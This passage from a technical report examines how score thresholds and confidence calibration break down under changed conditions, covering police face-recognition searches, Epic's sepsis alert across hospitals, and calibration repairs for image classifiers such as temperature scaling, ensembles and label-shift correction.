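- The ten matchers were copies of one design, AdaFace, trained on the same photographs and differing only in their random starting values. Matchers from different companies might disagree more about strangers, which would help, and also about the right person, which would hurt.
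- The largest database held 51,704 photographs. In one with millions, a stranger may resemble the probe so closely that every matcher picks the same wrong person.

Another method from the same research group uses a single matcher and checks where the top candidate's other stored photographs rank. If the candidate is the right person, those should also rank near the top. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), when the top two results for a good probe were photographs of the same person, the person being searched for was in the database about 85% of the time. Half of the searches were for people in the database. If only one in ten were, and nothing else changed, that figure would fall to about 39%. The method also needs several photographs of each person, which many databases lack.

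### Whether blur causes more false matches

Two experiments appear to disagree about how image quality affects false positives, but they can both be right because they used different rules and counted different events. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) found that blur and low resolution increase false positives. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) found that false positives are most common when the image is close to its original quality.

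Suppose a sharp probe scores 0.80 against the right person's stored photograph and 0.45 against the closest stranger's. Blur lowers the right person's score to 0.40 and the stranger's to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.495, the software returns the right person for the sharp probe and nobody for the blurred one, which is a miss but not a false positive. With a threshold of 0.35, or none at all, it ranks the stranger first for the blurred probe.

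Bhatta and colleagues applied no threshold and always took the top candidate. Everyone they searched for was in the database, and the reference photographs were good. Across three matchers, blur lowered the scores for the right person but hardly changed the highest score for a stranger. With ArcFace, one of the matchers, a stranger ranked first in over 1% of searches for women at the heaviest blur, and in more than 10% when the probe was 28 × 28 pixels.

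They call this share the FPIR, a rate that NIST measures only on people who are not in the database. A search without a threshold returns candidates for those people too. Michael King, a co-author, searched for his own face in a database that did not include him and got ten candidates with scores of 0.33 to 0.37, on a scale where a likely match scores above 0.7, according to slides from a 2023 talk (King, 2023).

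Cuellar and colleagues used the threshold that the software's developers recommend and returned every candidate that passed it. In each of 256 runs, they searched for 167 computer-generated faces, about half of them in a database of 167. As they degraded the search images, scores fell for people both in and outside the database, so fewer outsiders passed the threshold and misses rose. Low contrast and excessive brightness were exceptions and could produce many false positives.

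They warn that false positives are therefore most likely when an image looks ideal and investigators are least inclined to doubt the result. But a sharp image also produces many more correct matches, so a candidate found with a sharp image may still be more trustworthy than one found with a blurred image. Their false positive rate alone isn't enough to determine whether it is.

With good reference photographs, blur mostly causes misses if the threshold stays unchanged, but it causes wrong names if there is no threshold or if the operator lowers it to get results back. British police chiefs reversed their stricter setting in 2024 because forces complained that too few searches returned anyone. Pressure to lower the threshold will be greatest where images are worst.

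Poor reference photographs weaken the protection of a fixed threshold. *When Probe and Gallery are Low Quality* (2026), a CVF workshop paper by Pangelinan, King and Bowyer, studies the case where both images are poor. Its subtitle reports falling accuracy and growing differences between demographic groups. In their later experiment, Pangelinan and colleagues cite this paper and two earlier studies for false positive rates above 20% when the probe, the stored photographs or both are poor. If those studies measured the rate as Bhatta and colleagues did, the figure is how often a stranger outranks the right person, not how often a stranger passes a threshold.

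A threshold can also fail to stop strangers when images are very poor. Rite Aid's system applied one, but its watchlist of bad stills still produced many false alerts. *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reports a test with 5 pixels between the eyes, in which ArcFace scored 21 of 32 pairs of strangers above a fixed threshold, but only 6 of 32 pairs showing the same person. This is strange, since AdaFace's fixed threshold rejected almost every stranger at the same eye distance. The test used few pairs, a laxer threshold and strangers chosen for their resemblance. Even so, an operator shouldn't assume that a threshold will reject strangers in bad images until somebody has tested that particular product.

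### Group differences that image quality does not explain

Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tested whether adjusting for image quality makes scores mean the same thing for everybody, as it should if poor images were the whole problem. For use in court, forensic laboratories convert a similarity score into a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable that score is if the two images show the same person than if they show different people.

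Geradts, who works at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, generated 4,991 artificial people from 18 ancestry groups and rendered them as passport photographs, security camera stills and video. He tested eight matchers, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use. For each type of image, he set a threshold that would pass an average of one in 1,000 comparisons between strangers. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On stills and video, the matchers confused strangers of South Asian, Southeast Asian or Afro-Caribbean ancestry with one another two to three times as often as average, and almost never confused Europeans.

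A single conversion from scores to likelihood ratios therefore overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others, with about a fivefold gap between the extremes. Accounting for image quality made one matcher's ratios for video much more accurate overall but did not change the gap between groups.

The equality on passport photographs probably doesn't hold for real people. NIST has found large differences between groups on good portraits, and in one set of good photographs of real faces, Geradts found false match rates 6 to 19 times higher for the worst-affected group than for the least affected. The direction of the bias on poor images is better supported, because tests on two collections of real faces confirmed that a single conversion understates the evidence for white faces. The size of that bias is uncertain, since it roughly halved with a second image generator.

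Training on poor images doesn't seem to solve this either. *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data* (Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues, 2026) found that the training settings with the best average accuracy did not spread errors more evenly across four groups.

At its default setting, the commercial system Geradts tested found no face in 22% of the images, mostly small faces in stills and video. After he lowered the minimum distance between the eyes, that fell to 3.3%. A tester who kept the default and counted only the images in which the software found a face would have dropped most of the difficult cases without noticing, and the results would have looked better than they should.

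### What a reviewer can see in a poor image

Police forces usually respond to concerns about false candidates by saying that a person checks them. Merino and colleagues tested how well people do this when the probe image is poor. They showed 320 pairs of photographs to 100 untrained students and university employees. One photograph in each pair was sharp, and the other had 5 to 30 pixels between the eyes. Because a candidate list also consists of people who resemble the probe, the researchers chose hard pairs, either two strangers whom ArcFace scored as similar or two photographs of the same person that it scored as dissimilar. Participants had 15 seconds per pair.

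| Pixels between the eyes | People: correct | People: certainty | ArcFace: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

Certainty is an average in which a firm yes or no counts as 100%, "probably" as 50% and "unsure" as zero. It barely changed while accuracy fell from two thirds to a half, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor indicator of whether the image was good enough to judge.

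The 35.9% at the bottom is below chance, which makes sense only if "unsure" answers counted as incorrect. The certainty score implies that at most 29% of the answers at that size were "unsure", so the other answers were right about half the time at best, no better than chance.

With 10 to 30 pixels between the eyes, ArcFace was far more accurate than the human participants. At these resolutions, a reviewer is less accurate than the software whose mistakes they are supposed to catch. At 10 pixels, participants correctly rejected 57% of the pairs of strangers. If a reviewer did equally well on real candidates, they would fail to confidently reject more than four in ten false candidates.

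Trained examiners with more time should do better, and this test did not include any. But training doesn't restore detail that the camera never recorded. Merino and colleagues cite an experiment by Norell and colleagues in which forensic experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best images to 45–54% on the worst. A reviewer can still use information the matcher lacks, such as a tattoo, a person's height or evidence that a suspect was elsewhere. A reviewer can also refuse to search with an image too poor to use, which may be the most useful check.

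In the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a face search, in Detroit, the analyst did neither. Merino and colleagues reconstruct the case from court documents. The analyst rated the security camera still as poor and searched about 49 million photographs with two companies' algorithms, each of which returned 243 candidates. One algorithm ranked an expired driving licence photograph of a man named Williams ninth. The other did not return him at all, and neither list included his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. The analyst nevertheless found several features "consistent" between the still and the expired licence photograph, and Williams became the investigative lead. Disagreement between matchers and a missing second photograph, the two signals that researchers now propose to use, were both present in the search results.

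A witness may not correct the mistake either. Police sometimes put the person found by a face search into a photo lineup. If that person is innocent, they are at an unusual disadvantage, because the software chose them out of thousands or millions of people for looking like the culprit. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* notes that there is little if any research on how accurate witnesses are in such lineups.

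### Custody photographs in Scotland

Poor image quality can also make a search fail before any threshold applies. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* (2025) describes a software fault that shrank custody photographs below the recommended minimum of 20 kilobytes. Further compression made them unsuitable for face search in the Police National Database. The fault affected a "sizeable portion" of the photographs that Police Scotland took between 2019 and 2024. A search for someone in those photographs could return nothing, whatever the threshold.

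The minimum size keeps very poor reference photographs from producing false matches. But officers who get no candidates can't tell whether the suspect is unknown to the police or has an unusable photograph on file.

About 98% of the 4,006 face searches that Police Scotland ran in 2023–24 produced no lead. That total includes 193 searches of a database of child abuse images. The other 3,813 were searches of the Police National Database, and 57 of them (1.5%) produced a lead. According to the review, the rest failed to produce "any potential matches". That is hard to reconcile with the national figure, since 56% of searches returned a possible match before police chiefs raised the threshold in 2024. The Scottish figure probably counts only candidates that passed a human check.

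Bad custody photographs may be one reason for so few leads, but poor probe images, suspects who were never in the database and cautious reviewers could also have contributed. Police Scotland could not tell how much each mattered because it kept no data on false positives, misses or search outcomes. A person always checked the candidates, but the guidance for staff did not cover the technology's limits or people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion.

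The commissioner recommended that Police Scotland improve the resolution of its custody photographs before joining the Home Office's new face matching service. The review also urges extreme caution in trying to repair the old photographs by reversing their compression, because a photograph that software can't fully restore may no longer be a reliable record of the person's face.

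## The Epic sepsis score: one alert threshold in different hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and about one in three patients who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often can't tell at first whether a patient has sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model is software meant to warn them sooner. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies electronic record software to a large share of American hospitals. The model uses data from each patient's record, including age, other illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and medication, to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. When the score reaches the hospital's threshold, staff get an alert.

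*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8 on the score's scale of 0 to 100. A committee at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, chose 6. Piatek, in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, describes the score as the percentage chance of sepsis within six hours, so a patient who scores 6 should have a 6% chance. The threshold can be this low because few patients develop sepsis in any given few hours.

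Epic built the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic told customers that the model had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks patients, so a hospital couldn't use it to work out how many alerts to expect at a threshold of 6, or how many would be right.

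### Michigan's results at a threshold of 6

In 2021, Andrew Wong and other Michigan researchers published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they called the first independent validation of the score. They examined about 38,500 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis, Fierce Healthcare reported. The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range.

At the threshold of 6, the model alerted in 18% of stays. It caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught 18% of the cases, and 7% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis. The model therefore did a little less than twice as well as chance.

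Those figures count an alert as right if sepsis followed at any point in the stay. Patient Safety Solutions' *EPIC Sepsis Prediction Tool Falls Short* (2021) reports from the same study that staff who responded every time a score passed the threshold would have had to assess 109 patients to find one who developed sepsis within four hours, a precision of 0.9%. If the score were a six-hour probability, at least 6% of those patients should have developed sepsis within six hours. The extra two hours can hardly account for the difference between 0.9% and 6%.

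The model flagged 183 septic patients who received antibiotics late, which is 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. Jercich wrote instead that the model identified only 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed. The model missed another 1,709 septic patients, and Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of those got timely antibiotics, which leaves about 680 who did not. Clinicians were therefore late in treating about 870 patients, and the model flagged about one in five of them, rather than 7%. The model issued about 7,000 alerts, or 38 for each late-treated patient it flagged.

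### Different definitions, different timing

University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong. The two sides had defined sepsis differently. Epic counted a case as sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria close to those used by US public health and Medicare officials.

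Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a newer version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. They judged the same scores for the same patients by three standard definitions of sepsis, and the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. They also cite an outside validation of the original model that used diagnosis codes to define sepsis, much as Epic had, and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

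Timing matters even more. Kamran and colleagues analyzed 77,582 stays at Michigan Medicine, keeping the original model, the patients and the threshold of 6 the same and changing only which scores they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
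| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A researcher could therefore have used the same hospital's data to report an AUROC higher than Epic's or one no better than chance. The last row is the most relevant to patients, since an alert is of little use once a doctor has ordered antibiotics or a blood culture. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the stays, so an alert with a precision of 5% was correct about as often as flagging stays at random.

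Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model was partly detecting doctors' own suspicions of sepsis, because its inputs included antibiotics. This is plausible, but earlier prediction is also harder. Under the same restriction, Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47, while a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51. More than half of the fall for Epic's model may therefore be unrelated to antibiotics or other orders.

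The prevalence of sepsis does not by itself change AUROC, but it does change precision. At the 2021 study's error rates, precision would be about 7% in a hospital where 4% of patients develop sepsis and 21% in one where 12% do.

So the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range reflects more than the move to a new hospital. To isolate the effect of that move, someone would have to apply Epic's definition and timing to Michigan's patients.

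### One model in nine hospitals

Lyons and colleagues came closer to isolating the hospital's effect in 2023 by comparing the original model's performance across nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients.

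*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for each of nine hospitals. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis had the lowest values, 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, the link between sepsis frequency and AUROC is weak. A hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while one with a rate of 6.5% had 0.60. The evidence that frequency predicts performance therefore comes mostly from two hospitals, and nine are too few to separate the effect of frequency from the effects of cancer and other illnesses.

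Patel and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.65 for the model, but nine of the eleven results in that average come from this network. The other two come from Michigan Medicine over overlapping periods, so the average probably counts some patients twice. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would learn more from the range of results than from the average.

Results at a threshold of 6 also varied. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, less than half of Michigan's 33%. Precision was 7.6%, and the median warning time was zero minutes. Conditions can also change within a hospital. Piatek reports that sepsis alerts jumped across 24 hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

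### Whether another threshold would have helped

Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying the researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". In the statement Jercich quotes, the company said such a threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while attending physicians and nurses would need a higher one. It also said each health system must set thresholds for each type of user. But the study's threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan Medicine used it for alerts.

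Epic was right that different users need different thresholds, but changing the threshold only helps if the score ranks patients well. Suppose that at one hospital nearly all septic patients score above 30 and nearly everybody else scores below it. At another, every score is half as high, perhaps because staff order fewer tests. A threshold of 30 would miss most cases there, but 15 would work as well as 30 does at the first hospital, because the score still ranks septic patients above the others.

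If septic patients and everybody else have nearly the same spread of scores, moving the threshold mainly changes the number of alerts. At any threshold, a patient who triggers an alert is hardly more likely to have sepsis than a patient chosen at random.

Michigan's results with the original model look much more like this second problem. The model missed 67% of cases and flagged 18% of stays. Raising the threshold would have made it miss more cases, and lowering it would have made it flag more stays.

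### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the original formula with a large set of decision trees. It also replaced the billing codes with a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which looks for organ dysfunction around the time clinicians order cultures and antibiotics. Hospitals can also train the new version on their own patients' records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

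Researchers tested the new version of the Epic sepsis score on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems, each of which had first tuned it on local data. To compare the systems, they found the threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
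| False alarms among patients without sepsis | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |

The new version ranks patients much better than the original, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84. When Wong and colleagues measured the new version against the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, its AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

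Even with local tuning, the threshold didn't transfer. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, probably far fewer. Michigan's threshold of 14 would have caught more than 60% of cases at Emory, but with more false alarms.

Differences in sepsis rates don't explain the different thresholds. MetroHealth had the least sepsis, so it should have needed a low threshold, but it needed the second highest. The thresholds do rise with the share of cases that began in the emergency department, though four health systems are too few to show that this is the cause. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a stay, which may also be why septic patients score higher at Emory and MetroHealth.

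Michigan has some of both problems. A threshold of 14 brings its catch rate level with the others, but the hospital still gets about four times MetroHealth's rate of false alarms because the model ranks its patients less well. The 60% catch rate also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the score that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so the alert could warn staff in advance of only about 42% of all cases.

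Precision is also much lower when an alert counts as correct only if sepsis follows within four hours. At the same thresholds, this was true of only 2% to 4% of the scores that would have set off an alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, finds a similar gap for the new version. The AUROC was 0.86 when each patient counted once and 0.62 when every prediction counted separately.

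The new version was already sending alerts in all four systems, and those alerts may have influenced the results. An alert can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, which help a patient qualify as a sepsis case. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from staff during their test of 198,494 encounters. By the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic had reported for this version. Precision was 20% at a 60% catch rate, at the top of Epic's range of 14% to 20%.

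About two thirds of those encounters were emergency visits by people who went home without being admitted, and many of these patients were probably easy to rank below septic patients. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was only 0.75. The 0.89 is therefore not directly comparable with the 0.63 from Michigan's 2021 study, which covered only admitted patients.

A threshold of 9 best balanced missed cases against false alarms for all encounters, but the best threshold for patients admitted through the emergency department was 18. So even one hospital group, with a model trained on its own records, may need more than one threshold. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Precision never exceeded 50%, even at scores that few patients reached.

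Hospitals are still better placed than police forces to find the right threshold, because they can check later records for patients who developed sepsis without an alert. Those records have gaps too, because Sepsis-3 doesn't count patients who never received cultures and antibiotics. And if an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, the hospital will record the alert as a false alarm.

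## Classifier calibration under shift: experiments and repairs

Hospitals can't fully check a sepsis score because patient records don't always show who had sepsis. Researchers who study image classifiers mostly avoid this problem because they know the correct label for every picture. They can calibrate a model on one set of pictures, test it on damaged or different ones, and measure how far its confidence scores drift from its accuracy.

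### Temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the neural networks of the mid-2010s were badly overconfident. A 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5%. An older five-layer design was less accurate, but its ECE was only 4.9%. Training is a likely cause, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still improve its training score by becoming more confident.

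Guo and colleagues recommended a very simple correction called temperature scaling. It divides each category's raw number, z, by one constant, T, before the numbers become probabilities:

confidence = the largest of exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T) over the categories k.

The developer chooses the T that makes the right answers most probable on a set of labelled examples kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers every confidence score. If the raw numbers for three categories are 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87 at T = 1 and 0.67 at T = 2. The top category stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For the 110-layer network, this one constant cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%.

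With two categories, temperature scaling also leaves the ranking of cases unchanged. At T = 2, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, so a policy that moved its threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 would act on the same cases. The new threshold reflects the model's accuracy better, but it separates right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

Guo and colleagues assumed that the examples used to choose T and the examples used to test it came from the same distribution. That assumption often fails in deployment.

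### Clean calibration, damaged images

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) calibrated image classifiers on clean pictures, then tested them on 80 damaged versions of each test set, covering 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, at five levels each. The table shows the median ECE across these versions and the ECE that the worst quarter exceeded. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in 10 categories, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000.

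| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, worst quarter above | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, worst quarter above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ten networks averaged | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

Temperature scaling still helped on these pictures, but not enough for the scores to keep their meaning. In a quarter of the CIFAR-10 versions, confidence and accuracy differed by more than 18 percentage points on average. On a different task, predicting clicks on advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse when the researchers scrambled some of the input data, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%.

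Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks, called an ensemble, worked best on the pictures. The networks' predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so the average is less confident on unfamiliar inputs, as it should be. Five networks gave most of the benefit, though running five takes about five times as much computation as running one.

Even an ensemble has trouble with inputs that belong to none of its categories. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise ten classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on sequences from those classes and 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given a confidence of 0.9 or above were right. This figure depends on how many unfamiliar bacteria were in the mix, since any answer the classifier gave for those was wrong.

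### Abstaining can widen gaps between groups

In selective prediction, a system answers only above a confidence threshold and passes the rest to a person. This usually raises average accuracy. But Jones, Sagawa and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that it can raise accuracy much less for some groups than for others, or even lower it for some groups.

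The experiments used five datasets in which models learn misleading shortcuts. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lung already have a chest tube, so a model can learn to rely on the tube to identify the condition. It then does badly on patients with fluid and no tube, who may be undiagnosed.

On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the model was right 65% of the time on its worst group and 77% on the next worst. When it answered only the half of all cases where it was most confident, those figures rose to 75% and 95%. Accuracy improved for every group, but the gap between these two grew from 12 points to 20. On a hair-colour task, accuracy for the worst group fell as the confidence threshold rose, because the model was most confident in its answers for that group when they were wrong.

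A simple example shows how this can happen. Each case has a margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes cases with margins between −1 and 1. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In a group whose curve is centred on 1, the threshold raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a group centred on −0.25, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric curves of this general shape, accuracy before any abstention determines whether a threshold helps or hurts.

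Training the model to be about equally accurate for every group largely solved the problem in the tests, and abstention then helped each group. This training requires group labels for the training data, which the developer often doesn't have.

### Whether newer models hold up better

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent image models with three older ones and found the recent ones underconfident on ordinary ImageNet test pictures. On ImageNet-V2, a fresh set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, the recent models' expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, while the older models' rose by 2 to 5.

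The recent models look robust partly because two errors cancel. They start out underconfident, and shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Recalibrating on clean data removes the underconfidence that would have offset the effect of shift. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to pictures it gets right 90% of the time, and recalibration raises the score to 0.9. If poor image quality then cuts accuracy on such pictures to 80%, the original score would be correct and the recalibrated one would be 10 points too high. At the worst level of image damage, temperature scaling left the ECE of EVA, one of the recent models, 3.4 points higher than it was without adjustment.

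The advantage didn't carry over when Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error rose with image damage for both recent and older designs. Standard training can also still produce overconfidence. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that a common image network was best calibrated around the 60th of 200 passes through its training data. After that, accuracy rose slightly but ECE grew. Underconfidence therefore seems to come from particular training recipes, not from newer models in general.

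The broadest test used real changes instead of artificially damaged images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, with shifts such as a different X-ray scanner, a different staining method for tissue samples, or wildlife cameras in new places. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles also improved calibration. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones.

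Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures unrelated to the task to the examples used for calibration, about one for every ten ordinary examples. This simple change worked surprisingly well for single models under shift. It probably makes the calibrated model more cautious about everything, which would explain why calibration on unshifted data often got worse. Adding textures often harmed the calibration of ensembles.

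These methods still fail under severe shifts. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added a small classifier to each of 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite or everyday pictures. On clean satellite and aerial images, the average ECE was below 4%. When they added artificial cloud, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34% at the middle of five levels and to 15% at the highest, where the ECE ranged from 32% to 82%. Low accuracy is unsurprising when cloud completely hides the land, but a useful confidence score would have fallen too, because a threshold can't screen out wrong answers that score high.

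Clean tests were also nearly useless for choosing among the 16 encoders. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the encoders by calibration error on clean images and again at the middle level of cloud. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means identical orders and around 0 means unrelated ones. A customer who picked the best-calibrated encoder on the provider's test data would have done little better than one who picked at random.

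Ensembles failed here too, which seems to conflict with the earlier results. But these ensembles combined five small classifiers on top of the same encoder, while Ovadia and colleagues trained ten complete networks. Classifiers that share an encoder also share its mistakes, so they are less likely to disagree about a cloudy image.

### Recalibration with local labels

The most direct repair is to collect labelled examples where the system is used and fit the correction to them. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) trained networks on two collections of handwritten digits and tested them on photographs of house numbers. For a small network, the ECE was 61.9% with no adjustment, 61.3% with temperature scaling based on the handwritten digits, and 1.0% when the correction used labels from the house numbers.

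A model can have a low ECE and still be inaccurate. If the 61.9% ECE was all overconfidence, the unadjusted network was right at most 38% of the time. After recalibration, few of its answers may score above 0.9, and a policy that refers anything lower to a person would then refer nearly everything. That is the right outcome for such a poor model, but it would surprise a customer who had planned for a few referrals a day.

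The correction should be simple if labels are scarce. Guo and colleagues tried a more flexible version of temperature scaling on pictures of 200 bird species. They fitted its 40,200 parameters to only 2,897 pictures, and the flexible version raised the ECE from 9.2% to 21.1%. Ordinary temperature scaling, which has one parameter, lowered it to 1.9%.

Local recalibration depends on future cases resembling the local sample. New cameras, a software update or a change in who uses the service can make that sample outdated.

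### Correcting for a new frequency of true cases

Correcting for label shift, a change only in how common true cases are, needs no retraining. A calibrated score combines the evidence in the case with the frequency of true cases in the test data. In odds, the two simply multiply, so the correction takes out the old frequency and puts in the new one:

new odds = old odds × (new frequency odds ÷ old frequency odds).

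Suppose a system gives a calibrated score of 0.9 on test data where half the cases are true. The score corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and the base-rate odds are 1 to 1. In a place where 5% of cases are true, the base-rate odds are 1 to 19, so the same score corresponds to odds of 9 × 1/19 = 0.47, or a probability of about 0.32. An operator who wants each accepted case to have at least a 90% chance of being true must raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.9 to about 0.994.

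The operator can sometimes estimate the new frequency without labels. If a system flags 80% of true cases and 10% of false ones, and it flags 13.5% of all cases in the new place, then the share of true cases, p, solves

0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.135,

which gives p = 5%.

All of this assumes that true cases look the same in both places, and that false cases do too. Suppose instead that the new place has no true cases, but poor images raise the false positive rate from 10% to 13.5%. The system flags the same share of cases, so the operator still concludes that 5% are true. Epic's sepsis score needed different thresholds in different hospitals, but the thresholds didn't follow the hospitals' sepsis rates, so this correction alone would not have been enough.

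### Weighting by resemblance to the new data

Another repair keeps the provider's labelled examples but gives more weight to those that resemble the new data. Suppose a model accepts 1,000 cases in the provider's test, 900 with sharp images and 100 with blurred ones. It is right on 95% of the sharp cases and 70% of the blurred ones, or 92.5% overall. If accepted cases at the new site are half sharp and half blurred, each sharp example gets a weight of 0.56 and each blurred one 5. This lowers the estimated accuracy to 82.5% without requiring labels for any new cases.

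The method assumes that, for any given input, each answer has the same chance of being right in both places, the condition researchers call covariate shift. It also assumes that the provider's data contain some examples of everything that occurs in the new place. If the test had no blurred images, for instance, there would be none to give extra weight, and even with a few, the estimate depends heavily on them. In the example, the 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 360 unweighted ones, by a standard formula.

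Real images are harder because the operator isn't told which features matter. On the house-number images, a weighting method left the small network's ECE at 63.7%, slightly worse than no adjustment. Dong and colleagues' method reduced it to 21.5% without labels from the new images. It is designed to make predictions with the same score equally likely to be right on the old and new images, and it doesn't require the inputs to match. The improvement is large, but an average gap of more than 20 points between confidence and accuracy is still too big for a threshold policy.

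### Calibration within groups

A model that is calibrated only on average across groups can become miscalibrated when the mix of groups changes. If it assigns 0.8 confidence to answers in two equally common languages, and gets 90% right in one and 70% in the other, its overall accuracy on those answers is 80%. That accuracy falls to 72% once nine in ten users write in the weaker language.

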